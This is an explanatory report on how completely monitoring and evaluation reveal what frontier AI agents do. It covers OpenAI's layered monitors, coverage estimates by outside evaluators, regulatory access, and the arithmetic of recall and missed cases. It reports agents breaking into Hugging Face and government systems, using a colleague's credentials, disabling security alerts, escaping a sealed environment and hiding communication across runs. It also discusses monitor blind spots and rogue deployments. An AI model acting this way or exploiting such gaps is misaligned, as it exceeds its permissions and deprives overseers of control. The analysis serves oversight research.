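# How completely monitoring and evaluation reveal what frontier AI systems do

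## What monitoring and evaluation record, and what complete visibility would require

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Their developers learn how they behave mainly through monitoring and evaluation. Monitoring means collecting and examining records of what a system does while it runs, whether in training, in testing, inside the company or with customers. Evaluation means giving a system prepared tasks and judging its responses, usually before release and again after each change. Both matter more now that developers have moved from chatbots, which answer one message at a time, to agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can change files, run programs and contact other computers for hours unwatched, so its developer depends on these methods to know what it did.

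One common instrument is a second AI model that reads the records of the first. Companies, outside organisations and governments already use such models during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Whether all these instruments together give a developer near-complete knowledge of a system's behaviour matters in practice. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misconduct monitors.

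### One task, from prompt to finished work

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to find out why an invoice-processing program fails its tests and fix it. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which it is allowed to access only one internal software repository. Forty minutes later, it reports that the program works. Along the way, it found another employee's password in a configuration file and used it to fetch a missing component. This example is invented, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists using other people's credentials to complete tasks among the behaviors the company's audits have found.

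The earliest evidence about this run comes from the evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tests with set criteria for judging responses, which was run before the engineer typed anything. OpenAI's suite tests whether agents get around explicit refusals, hide from users the obstacles that stopped them, take destructive actions or expose sensitive data, and carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The resulting scores might show, for example, that the model respected access restrictions in 97% of test cases (an invented figure). Such a score applies to the model in a particular harness, meaning the software, instructions and tools that the testers placed around it, and the tests did not include the invoice program.

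Once the task begins, the company's software writes a log, a stored record of what the system received, produced and did. The full log of one run is its transcript. Here it contains the engineer's request, the command that opened the configuration file, the file's contents, including the password, the command that used the password, and the closing message, which doesn't mention the password. If the company keeps the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, the transcript contains that too. The model might have written there that the software store has refused access and that the credential in the file could work.

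Other machines keep their own records. Network logs list connections between computers, and telemetry covers logins, file access, processor load and the like. Here the network log contains a login in the employee's name from the sandbox's address. An infrastructure alert is a rule that fires on a pattern like this. If nobody wrote a rule for it, the login triggers no alert and remains one of millions of log entries.

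The monitor is the program that flags misconduct in all this material. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains how it works. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers a model computes internally for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear because, according to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether the probes pick up unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips this layer, so at OpenAI the invoice task would go straight to Layer 1.

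There, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It reviews internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once). If the reviewer flags the borrowed password, an investigating agent in Layer 2 reconstructs the sequence of events from the available transcripts and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, telemetry and earlier incidents before it alerts a person. This is the first step that compares the login in the network log with the command in the transcript. NDTV Profit reports that, with paging switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes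 of the initial alert, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

The people responsible for the whole system see little of this directly. They look at a dashboard that summarizes logs, alerts and test scores. If the reviewer flagged the password, it appears there as one more open alert beside the 97% score from the evaluation suite.

### What it did, why, and what it would do

OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts. A complete log is enough to establish what the agent did, but knowing what a system did can be very different from other kinds of knowledge about it.

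Investigators can't tell from the logged command alone why the agent turned off the alerts. According to OpenAI, a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. An agent trying to escape detection could have left the same command in the log. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators need the agent's written reasoning, measurements from inside the model, or an experiment that repeats the task with a different instruction to see whether the alerts stay on.

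Records of past events do not show what a system would do in situations it has not yet met, such as whether it would switch off alerts if they slowed its work. Evaluators try to find out by constructing situations and observing how the system behaves. OpenAI describes the aim as knowing how far a model will behave as intended "across every situation it might encounter", adds that nobody can test this exhaustively, and treats its evaluations as proxies.

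Monitoring mainly shows what a system did and evaluation mainly shows what it would do, though each provides some evidence about the other. Months of monitored use also support forecasts, as long as future use resembles those months. OpenAI warns that its internal traffic reflects the habits of its own researchers and may be a poor guide to other settings. The agent's reasons matter so much because they connect its past behavior with its future behavior, and the same logged command can support nearly opposite forecasts depending on why the agent ran it. If the agent misread an instruction, clearer wording should fix the problem, and there is little reason to expect it where no such instruction is given. If the agent was evading its monitors, similar trouble is likely wherever it is monitored.

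### Visibility and the terms close to it

Visibility here means how much of a system's conduct the people responsible for it know about in time to use that knowledge. Monitorability is a property of the system itself, the degree to which an observer can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. METR suggests that chain-of-thought reasoning may increase monitorability by making problems such as cheating easier to detect. Two models with the same logging and the same monitor can differ in monitorability if one writes out its reasoning in plain words and the other does not.

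Visibility can also fall when developers log as much as before. Models with "latent reasoning" designs work through a problem in internal numbers instead of written words, so a developer that adopted one could store every message and command and still learn less from them. *Loss of oversight*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, records disagreement among experts over whether these designs will become dominant.

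Interpretability is the study of those internal numbers to work out what they represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. The activation probes in OpenAI's Layer 0 are a modest application of it. Public transparency concerns what a company tells outsiders. It is separate from how much the company knows, since a company can withhold what it knows about its systems, or disclose all of it and still understand little about them. OpenAI published the case of the disabled alerts under a reporting framework meant to let others examine its evidence and its interpretation.

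Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has an exact definition for an idea close to visibility. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over a stretch of time, together with its known inputs, are enough to determine its internal state. Take a system with two internal variables, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y, which an engineer reads at each step t:

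x₁(t+1) = 0.5 · x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2 · x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The variable x₂ is not part of the output and does not influence x₁. If x₁ starts at 8, the first four readings are 8, 4, 2, 1 whether x₂ starts at 1 or at 100. After ten steps x₂ is 1,024 in the first run and 102,400 in the second, but no number of readings, however precise, can distinguish the two runs. If x₂ instead feeds into x₁, so that x₁(t+1) = 0.5 · x₁(t) + x₂(t), the first two readings are 8 and 5 in the first run and 8 and 104 in the second. The engineer can then recover the starting value of x₂ by subtracting half the first reading from the second.

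Kálmán's general test does the same with matrices. A row C represents the output, and a matrix A represents the step from one moment to the next. A system with two variables is observable exactly when neither of the rows C and CA is a multiple of the other. In the original example, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The second is half the first, so the system is not observable. Adding the link changes the second row to (0.5, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), so the system becomes observable.

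A perfect record of outputs can therefore leave part of a system entirely unknown. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because x₂ is out of reach, while a developer can in principle store every number inside its model. The comparison holds better if we treat the transcript as the output and the model's dispositions as the hidden variable. Two models that have produced identical transcripts on every task so far, but would act differently in some future situation, are like the two runs with identical readings. Engineers can often settle for less than the full state. Functional observability, a later concept, requires only that the outputs determine one chosen quantity. For an AI developer, that quantity might be whether a model would break a rule if it believed no one was watching. But Kálmán's test starts from known equations, and nobody has equations that relate a language model's dispositions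 to its text, so no such test can certify that an AI system's records suffice.

### The argument for near-complete visibility

A defender of the present tools can do without a theorem, and argue from the tools themselves. The argument has six premises:

1. Developers record nearly all of a system's activity.
2. Monitors recognise nearly all the conduct that matters in those records.
3. People can read the system's reasons, from its written reasoning or from measurements inside the model.
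4. Evaluation suites test enough situations.
5. Conduct in tests predicts conduct in use.
6. Alerts lead the responsible people to act in time.

People would know what the system did if its actions were recorded and recognized, and they would know why if its reasons were readable. If the two premises about tests also held, people would know what it would do next. The argument also needs the premise about alerts, because a flag in a database informs nobody until someone reads it.

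OpenAI says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a machine-learning conference paper, found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that reading this reasoning offers a way past treating advanced AI as an impenetrable "black box", but warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations were also hopeful about the method, but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known form of oversight.

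The best support for the claim of near-complete visibility is scale. Managers of people work from samples, complaints and impressions. No employer has ever had a complete written record of what its staff did all day, let alone running notes of what they were thinking, and no employer could have read one. If a company's agents completed 10,000 runs a day, each with a 200-page transcript (both figures are invented), they would produce two million pages. A person reading a page a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so the company would need more than 4,000 full-time readers to keep up. AI monitors can read all of it the same day, and read it again later if somebody thinks of a new thing to look for.

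Different tools can also cover each other's gaps. An agent's closing message may omit the password, but the transcript contains it; if the transcript is incomplete, the network log may still show the login. OpenAI combines fixed tests and observation of real use with adversarial auditing, in which AI auditors repeatedly alter tasks and surroundings to look for bad conduct. When the auditors find something the fixed tests missed, the company turns it into a new test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applies the same thinking to safeguards under the heading "defense in depth", an engineering term for using several barriers in a row so that others may still work if one fails.

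How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same case only 4% of the time. If the second monitor misses half of what the first missed, 10% of bad cases go undetected. If they miss exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 20%, and the second monitor adds expense and unwarranted reassurance but catches nothing more. Two AI models from one developer, reading the same transcript under similar instructions, could easily miss the same cases, so a claim that their misses are independent needs evidence.

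### How shortfalls multiply

Duplicate tools help only within a single step. A second monitor can catch what the first one misses, but it doesn't help with activity that nobody recorded or alerts that nobody reads. A bad act must be recorded, flagged and reviewed before anyone deals with it, and it can be missed at each of these steps.

The following figures are invented to show the calculation. An agent system commits 1,000 bad acts in a year. Monitors cover 95% of its activity, and 950 of the acts fall within that part. The monitors recognise 80% of these, which leaves 760 flagged. Staff act on 70% of the true alerts, or 532. The whole chain therefore deals with

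0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.532,

or about 53% of the bad acts, although no single step sounds alarming. Of the 468 others, 50 happened out of the monitors' reach, 190 passed in front of a monitor that did not recognise them, and 228 produced a correct alert that led nowhere. A dashboard could show 760 true alerts and a response rate of 70%. It would have no entry for the 240 acts that never raised an alert.

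Each figure is conditional on the one before it. The 80% is a share of the bad acts that monitors could read, and the 70% is a share of those they flagged. If the two figures were measured on quite different sets of cases, there is no reason to trust their product. The calculation also allows possible improvements to be compared. A second monitor that raises recognition from 80% to 90% brings the total to about 60%, whereas a better-staffed response team that raises action from 70% to 90% brings it to about 68%. To deal with 95% of bad acts, a developer would need each of the three steps to succeed more than 98% of the time. The calculation leaves out the premises about tests because those premises concern conduct that has not happened yet.

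The 95% figure needs the most care because it is the share of activity that is monitored, while the calculation requires the share of bad acts that occur in monitored activity. These are equal only if misconduct is as common in monitored activity as outside it. Suppose 20% of bad acts occur in the 5% of activity that is unmonitored, perhaps because unusual set-ups are both harder to connect to a monitor and more likely to go wrong. Then the first factor is 0.80 and the chain deals with about 45% of bad acts, although the dashboard still shows 95% coverage.

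## How much activity is recorded, and who can read the records

The argument for near-complete visibility starts from the premise that developers record nearly all of a system's activity. The usual support for it is a coverage figure, and coverage is a fraction:

coverage = activity a monitor can read ÷ all activity of the stated kind

The share of activity a monitor covers can depend heavily on what the total includes. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 1,000 runs in a day. Of these, 990 are short, with 10 steps each, and the other ten have 1,000 steps each, for a total of 19,900 steps. If the monitor can read every short run and none of the long ones, it covers 99% of runs but just under 50% of steps. If the company also counts 500 runs from a test environment that isn't connected to the monitor, coverage by runs drops to 66%, although the monitor reads the same runs as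 before.

A company can store transcripts that no monitor reads, and investigators can go back to them after an incident. Monitoring figures may therefore understate how much is recorded. They are still the better guide to visibility, because an unread transcript can't help anyone act in time.

### OpenAI's 99.9% and an outside estimate

In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behavior that the people responsible for a system don't intend. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then one of the company's most powerful models. It read the full context of each conversation, including everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mostly from custom or local set-ups.

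This figure is strong, but it covers only "internal coding traffic," which excludes all customer use and any internal agents that do other kinds of work.

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, later tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They worked at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, and METR published a short account on October 22. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they estimated that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. Codex traffic is part of a broader class of internal agent traffic, which comes from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 and goes through the Responses API, an interface through which software sends requests to OpenAI's models. The researchers estimated that roughly 75% to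 94% of this broader class was eligible, with "substantial uncertainty in both directions". The estimates describe the system as it existed on and before July 21.

For coding agents, the outsiders' estimate of eligible traffic is close to OpenAI's figure. The wider range of 75% to 94% for the broader class implies much weaker coverage of everything else. If Codex accounted for half of that class (an invented share), only about 51% to 89% of the other half could have been eligible. If Codex's share were larger, the eligible percentage of the rest would have to be even lower.

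"Eligible" is also a weaker word than "monitored", because it means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Bugs, errors or load shedding, in which an overloaded system drops some of its work, could still prevent some of the traffic from reaching one. The researchers saw reassuring information about errors. The monitor seemed to fail on less than 0.2% of requests, and with a few minor exceptions it received everything the agent had seen.

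A larger gap had opened elsewhere. The monitor did not check the moments when Codex agents condensed their earlier work. As a result, METR estimated, roughly a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic inside OpenAI probably escaped monitoring from May to July. Taken together, the estimates give

0.992 × 0.90 × 0.998 ≈ 0.89,

so monitors would have read about 89% of internal Codex traffic in those months. The result is rough. With a gap of 5% it would be 94%, and with a gap of 20% it would be 79%. METR could not be more exact because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure the gap. Nor does the calculation refute the claim of March, which concerned an earlier period. It does mean that a company can come close to its target on paper and miss a tenth of the traffic in practice. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the outsiders arrived and fixed it during their visit.

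The range of 75% to 94% leaves out agents on a separate service that OpenAI runs for internal research, because METR could not establish how much traffic that service carried. If it carried a third as much traffic as METR's estimate covers, and no monitor read any of it (both invented assumptions), the range would fall to between 56% and 70.5%. When the exercise began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. However, OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of these runs between March and June.

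These exclusions matter because misconduct may be concentrated in the excluded activity. OpenAI's research workloads had no monitors reading agents' reasoning in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A figure of 99% for coding agents did not cover those workloads.

The two researchers also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to evade monitoring. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, OpenAI has since said that it patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. OpenAI also described plans for a large expansion of its monitoring coverage. METR's exercise did not measure the expanded system, so the July estimates may understate coverage at the end of 2026. No outside estimate has replaced them.

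Total traffic is also growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on how its staff use coding agents, values the median researcher's daily use in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September. If traffic rises by 62% and coverage stays at 99.2%, unmonitored traffic also rises by 62%. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, nearly ten times the median, so a large amount of work could go unmonitored if just a handful of heavy users had unusual set-ups.

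### Activity outside developers' logs

All of these figures cover a developer's own staff using its own systems, where activity is easiest to record, but much of what AI models do happens elsewhere.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer receives no log of what these open-weight models do on other people's hardware. Whoever runs a model decides whether to keep a log, and can also modify the model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that safety advocates have long worried about downloadable systems because customising them can leave few guardrails. Nobody counts the copies of these models or the tasks they perform, so their total activity is unknown.

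If someone stole a closed model's weights, the developer could not see how the thief used them either. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report that the leading laboratories are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its report.

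Developers of closed models also lack records of some use. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not retain their prompts or the model's answers. The developer can still run automatic checks on each request as it is processed, but it has no transcript to examine afterwards. If a customer discovers months later that an agent did damage, only the customer's own records can show what happened.

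When an engineer runs an agent on a laptop, the model often runs on the developer's servers while its commands take effect on the laptop. The servers receive only what the harness sends back. If the agent starts a program that keeps running after the session ends, the transcript contains the command that started it but not what the program did later. An agent with broad permissions on the machine may also be able to change the records stored there. METR argued in October 2026 that, as AI systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure.

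Agents also affect computers that belong to other people. A transcript can show the request an agent sent to an outside server and the reply it received. Finding out whether the request altered a database, exposed someone's data or started another process requires the server's logs, which belong to its owner. The owner may not know that the request came from an AI agent. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June 2026, and that OpenAI's notice arrived nearly three months later in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

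Contact between agents can go unnoticed even when every agent leaves a full transcript. If one agent saves a note in a shared folder and another opens it an hour later, each transcript records only half of the exchange, and a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may find nothing wrong with either. Someone has to match times and file names across runs to see that the agents were communicating. This is easy with two agents, but Semafor reports that the investigation of the Hugging Face incident found more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged.

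Activity that nobody knows about is the hardest to count. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, and METR concluded that internal agents at that time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. This finding is not evidence that one occurred. But such agents would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage fraction, so a dashboard could display 100% coverage while they ran.

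### The conflict with privacy

Developers could close some of these gaps by keeping more of what customers send them, but customers have good reasons to object. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and businesses paste in contracts and unpublished source code. Under European data protection law, companies may collect only the personal data they need for a specific purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. A large archive of conversations would also be a target for theft.

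The conflict is milder inside a developer, where employees use company equipment for company work. That is probably one reason the highest coverage figures are for internal coding. It also makes those figures a poor guide to what a developer could achieve, or should attempt, with the public.

Aggregate analysis, such as the Clio system Anthropic described in 2024, is one attempt at a compromise. An AI model writes a short summary of each conversation's subject, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, then checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can learn what share of users want help debugging websites, for example, without opening anyone's conversation.

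This works well for questions about common uses. It can also reveal some coordinated abuse, because many accounts making nearly the same odd request will form a group. It is much less likely to reveal rare misconduct. Suppose the system analyses one million conversations and discards any group smaller than 1,000 (invented figures). If a model behaves deceptively in 40 of them, those 40 will either be discarded or end up in a larger group with a harmless title such as "help with office software". The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides the isolated cases that a safety team most needs to find. Lowering it would reveal more of those cases and also expose more information about individuals.

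A developer can instead have a monitor check each conversation as it happens, keep the ones it flags and delete the rest. This finds individual cases and limits what the developer stores. But if the monitor fails to recognise a new kind of misconduct, the developer cannot search the deleted conversations for it after learning what to look for.

### Who can read the records

Staff at the developer may be able to see the most: the transcripts, the monitors' flags and any measurements from inside the model. A customer sees less of the model but can observe more of its effects. For example, a firm that uses an agent to manage its accounts has its own instructions, the agent's answers and its own books. Developers commonly give customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text, and a customer can't check other customers' incidents to see whether its own was unusual. After an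 accident, the customer may know what broke and the developer may have the best evidence of why, so a full account requires both to share their evidence.

Governments and outside researchers have the least access to a model while a company is using it internally before release, which may be when access matters most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, raised this in a letter to the prime minister that it published on November 30, 2026. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them. Officials and independent researchers therefore risk learning about new capabilities late. Developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. Much of the data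 in AISI's own letter came from developers' internal assessments.

*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a long-running model that OpenAI had used internally on extended tasks. OpenAI paused its use after monitoring showed behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed. Outsiders who had seen only the test results would also have missed this behaviour.

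AISI's own access depends on voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on September 1 without giving the institute a chance to test it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Access had improved by October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone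 else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

Even secure access to models would not give outsiders the records of their internal use. Testers can give a model their own tasks and watch what it does, but they learn only what the developer chooses to tell them about its months of internal use. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management, but these will also be voluntary.

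Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documentation and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, with access that can include source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. By mid-October, Bot Mutiny notes, the EU's AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on subjects that included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. A request for information gives the regulator a company's account of its monitoring, rather than the transcripts themselves. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally.

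Audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028, when today's models will probably be several generations old. Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory independent audits.

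The most ambitious of those commitments is to place outside evaluators within the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on September 12 and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed and promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

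The summer exercise at OpenAI, which ended a month before the pledge, gives some idea of what such access involves. The two researchers could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that they were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They could examine how the monitor worked, but after finding one weakness, METR did not have enough access to check whether any agent had ever exploited it.

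The public also received less information than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the leaders of METR and Redwood Research received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted, and everyone else received a brief summary. OpenAI could remove whatever it judged confidential, and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. METR did endorse each finding it published. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

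Companies have a real reason for caution. The Straits Times reports that they fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and outside organisations can also attract thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work under supervision on company devices is a sensible response to this risk, but the risk is not a reason to give the company under examination the final say over what the public learns about the findings.

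David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's wider plan for regulation "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller companies can't. This is a fair objection to imposing identical duties on everyone who adapts a small model, but a much weaker one to placing evaluators in the few companies that run the most capable models internally for months, because those companies can afford it.

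Progress since the pledges has been modest. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on November 30 Amodei asked Congress to require embedded evaluators by law. This suggests that he does not expect promises to be enough. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was still calling for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

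Outsiders who do get access to the records have a great deal to read. The Hugging Face investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). One million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The AISI letter reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. It warns that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems. Evaluators and regulators would have to do the same, and what they could learn from the records would then be limited by how well those systems read them.

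## How well monitors recognise bad conduct in the records

A monitor that can read every transcript still has to pick out the bad ones. Its recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The people who review its alerts also care about precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad.

recall = bad cases flagged ÷ all bad cases

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

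precision = bad cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% (all these figures are invented). The sessions then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
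| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in twelve is correct. Precision is low because misconduct has a low base rate. Harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more alerts than the misconduct does. If 1,000 sessions were bad instead of 100, the same monitor would raise about 1,900 alerts, and nearly half would be correct.

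If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each alert, 1,090 alerts take about 363 hours, including 333 spent on harmless sessions. False alarms can also interrupt work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expects its teams to pause a flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the total to about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real, whereas raising recall to 99% would barely change the precision. But a developer who narrows what a monitor counts as suspicious to reduce false alarms usually loses some true alarms as well.

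OpenAI's monitoring layers ease this trade-off because later layers check what the first one flags. But later layers can also dismiss true alerts, so the first layer's recall would overstate how much the whole system catches.

The dashboard doesn't show the ten missed sessions. If the month had contained 1,000 bad sessions and the monitor had caught the same 90, recall would have been 9% instead of 90%. With the same false alarm rate, the monitor would have raised 1,089 alerts, one fewer than before, so the dashboard would have looked almost the same. Staff can work out precision by reading the alerts, but to work out recall they also need to know about bad sessions that the monitor didn't flag.

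### Where recall figures come from

Developers measure recall on bad cases that somebody has already found or invented. METR used invented cases in its January 2026 evaluations, namely runs in which an agent had completed a side task that the monitor was supposed to notice. It reported the "percent uncaught", the share of those runs that the monitor failed to flag, which is 100% minus recall. METR reported this figure separately for each pairing of an agent with a monitor, because the same monitor can do well against one agent and badly against another. A company that uses an old monitor on a new model therefore can't rely on the old recall figure.

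METR calculated a 95% confidence interval for each result by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of its own runs. The interval shows how much the figure might move if METR had drawn other runs of the same kind, but not whether those runs resemble the misconduct a company will face. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found in November that measured miss rates depend heavily on how the test cases are chosen. For one monitor, they ranged from 0.2% to 23%.

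Testing monitors on real incidents avoids relying on invented cases, but there are few such incidents, and developers know them well. OpenAI tests its monitors on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks. When it replayed the actions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. Diario TI points out that this was the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also strengthened the monitors because of that incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well they would recognise an unfamiliar one.

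An incident in September is better evidence because the misconduct was new. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. We can't calculate recall from one success, because that also requires knowing how many similar escapes nobody noticed.

### Estimating the cases nobody found

One way to look for misses is to check a random sample of what the monitor cleared, as OpenAI does with 5% of the activity that its activation probes pass. This works well when misses are common, but in the example above there are only ten among almost a million unflagged sessions. A 5% sample would contain about 50,000 sessions and have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of the ten. If it included one, scaling up would give an estimate of 20 misses, twice the true number. The reviewer would also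 have to recognise a bad session that the monitor had missed.

A second monitor offers another way. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a later catch carries the mark. Suppose monitor A finds 60 bad sessions and monitor B finds 50, and reviewers confirm all of them. Thirty sessions are on both lists. B has therefore found 30 of A's 60, which suggests that B finds about half of all bad sessions. Since B found 50, there should be about 100 in total:

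total ≈ (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different sessions, so both missed about 20. This estimate doesn't require knowing either monitor's recall or inventing test cases.

The estimate assumes that being on A's list makes a session no more or less likely to be on B's. This assumption fails if there is some kind of misconduct that neither monitor can detect. Another 50 or even 5,000 sessions of that kind would not change any of the three counts or the estimate of 100.

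Partial blind spots also distort the estimate. Suppose there are 200 bad sessions, 100 conspicuous and 100 subtle. Each monitor independently finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 90 in all. Their lists will share about 64 conspicuous sessions and one subtle one, so the formula gives (90 × 90) ÷ 65, or about 125 bad sessions. Together the monitors have found 115 distinct sessions, so the company would conclude that about ten remain undetected, when 85 do.

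The formula can also give too high a total if the monitors look for different things, because their findings may then overlap little. For example, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI uses separate investigating agents for security and for alignment, and that the security agents look for events that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. But two general-purpose monitors from one developer are more likely to catch the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones.

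Monitors work better together when they rely on different evidence. OpenAI has had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for moments when the user's mood worsened, and then look for something the model did that might explain the change. Conversations with such a decline were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. A user's frustration can therefore help identify a fault that looks unremarkable in the transcript, but this method misses cases where the user has been deceived and remains satisfied.

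The computing power required limits how much monitoring a developer can do. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output, though the figure varied widely between kinds of work. Running a second monitor of the same size on everything would double that.

### Misconduct that no single transcript reveals

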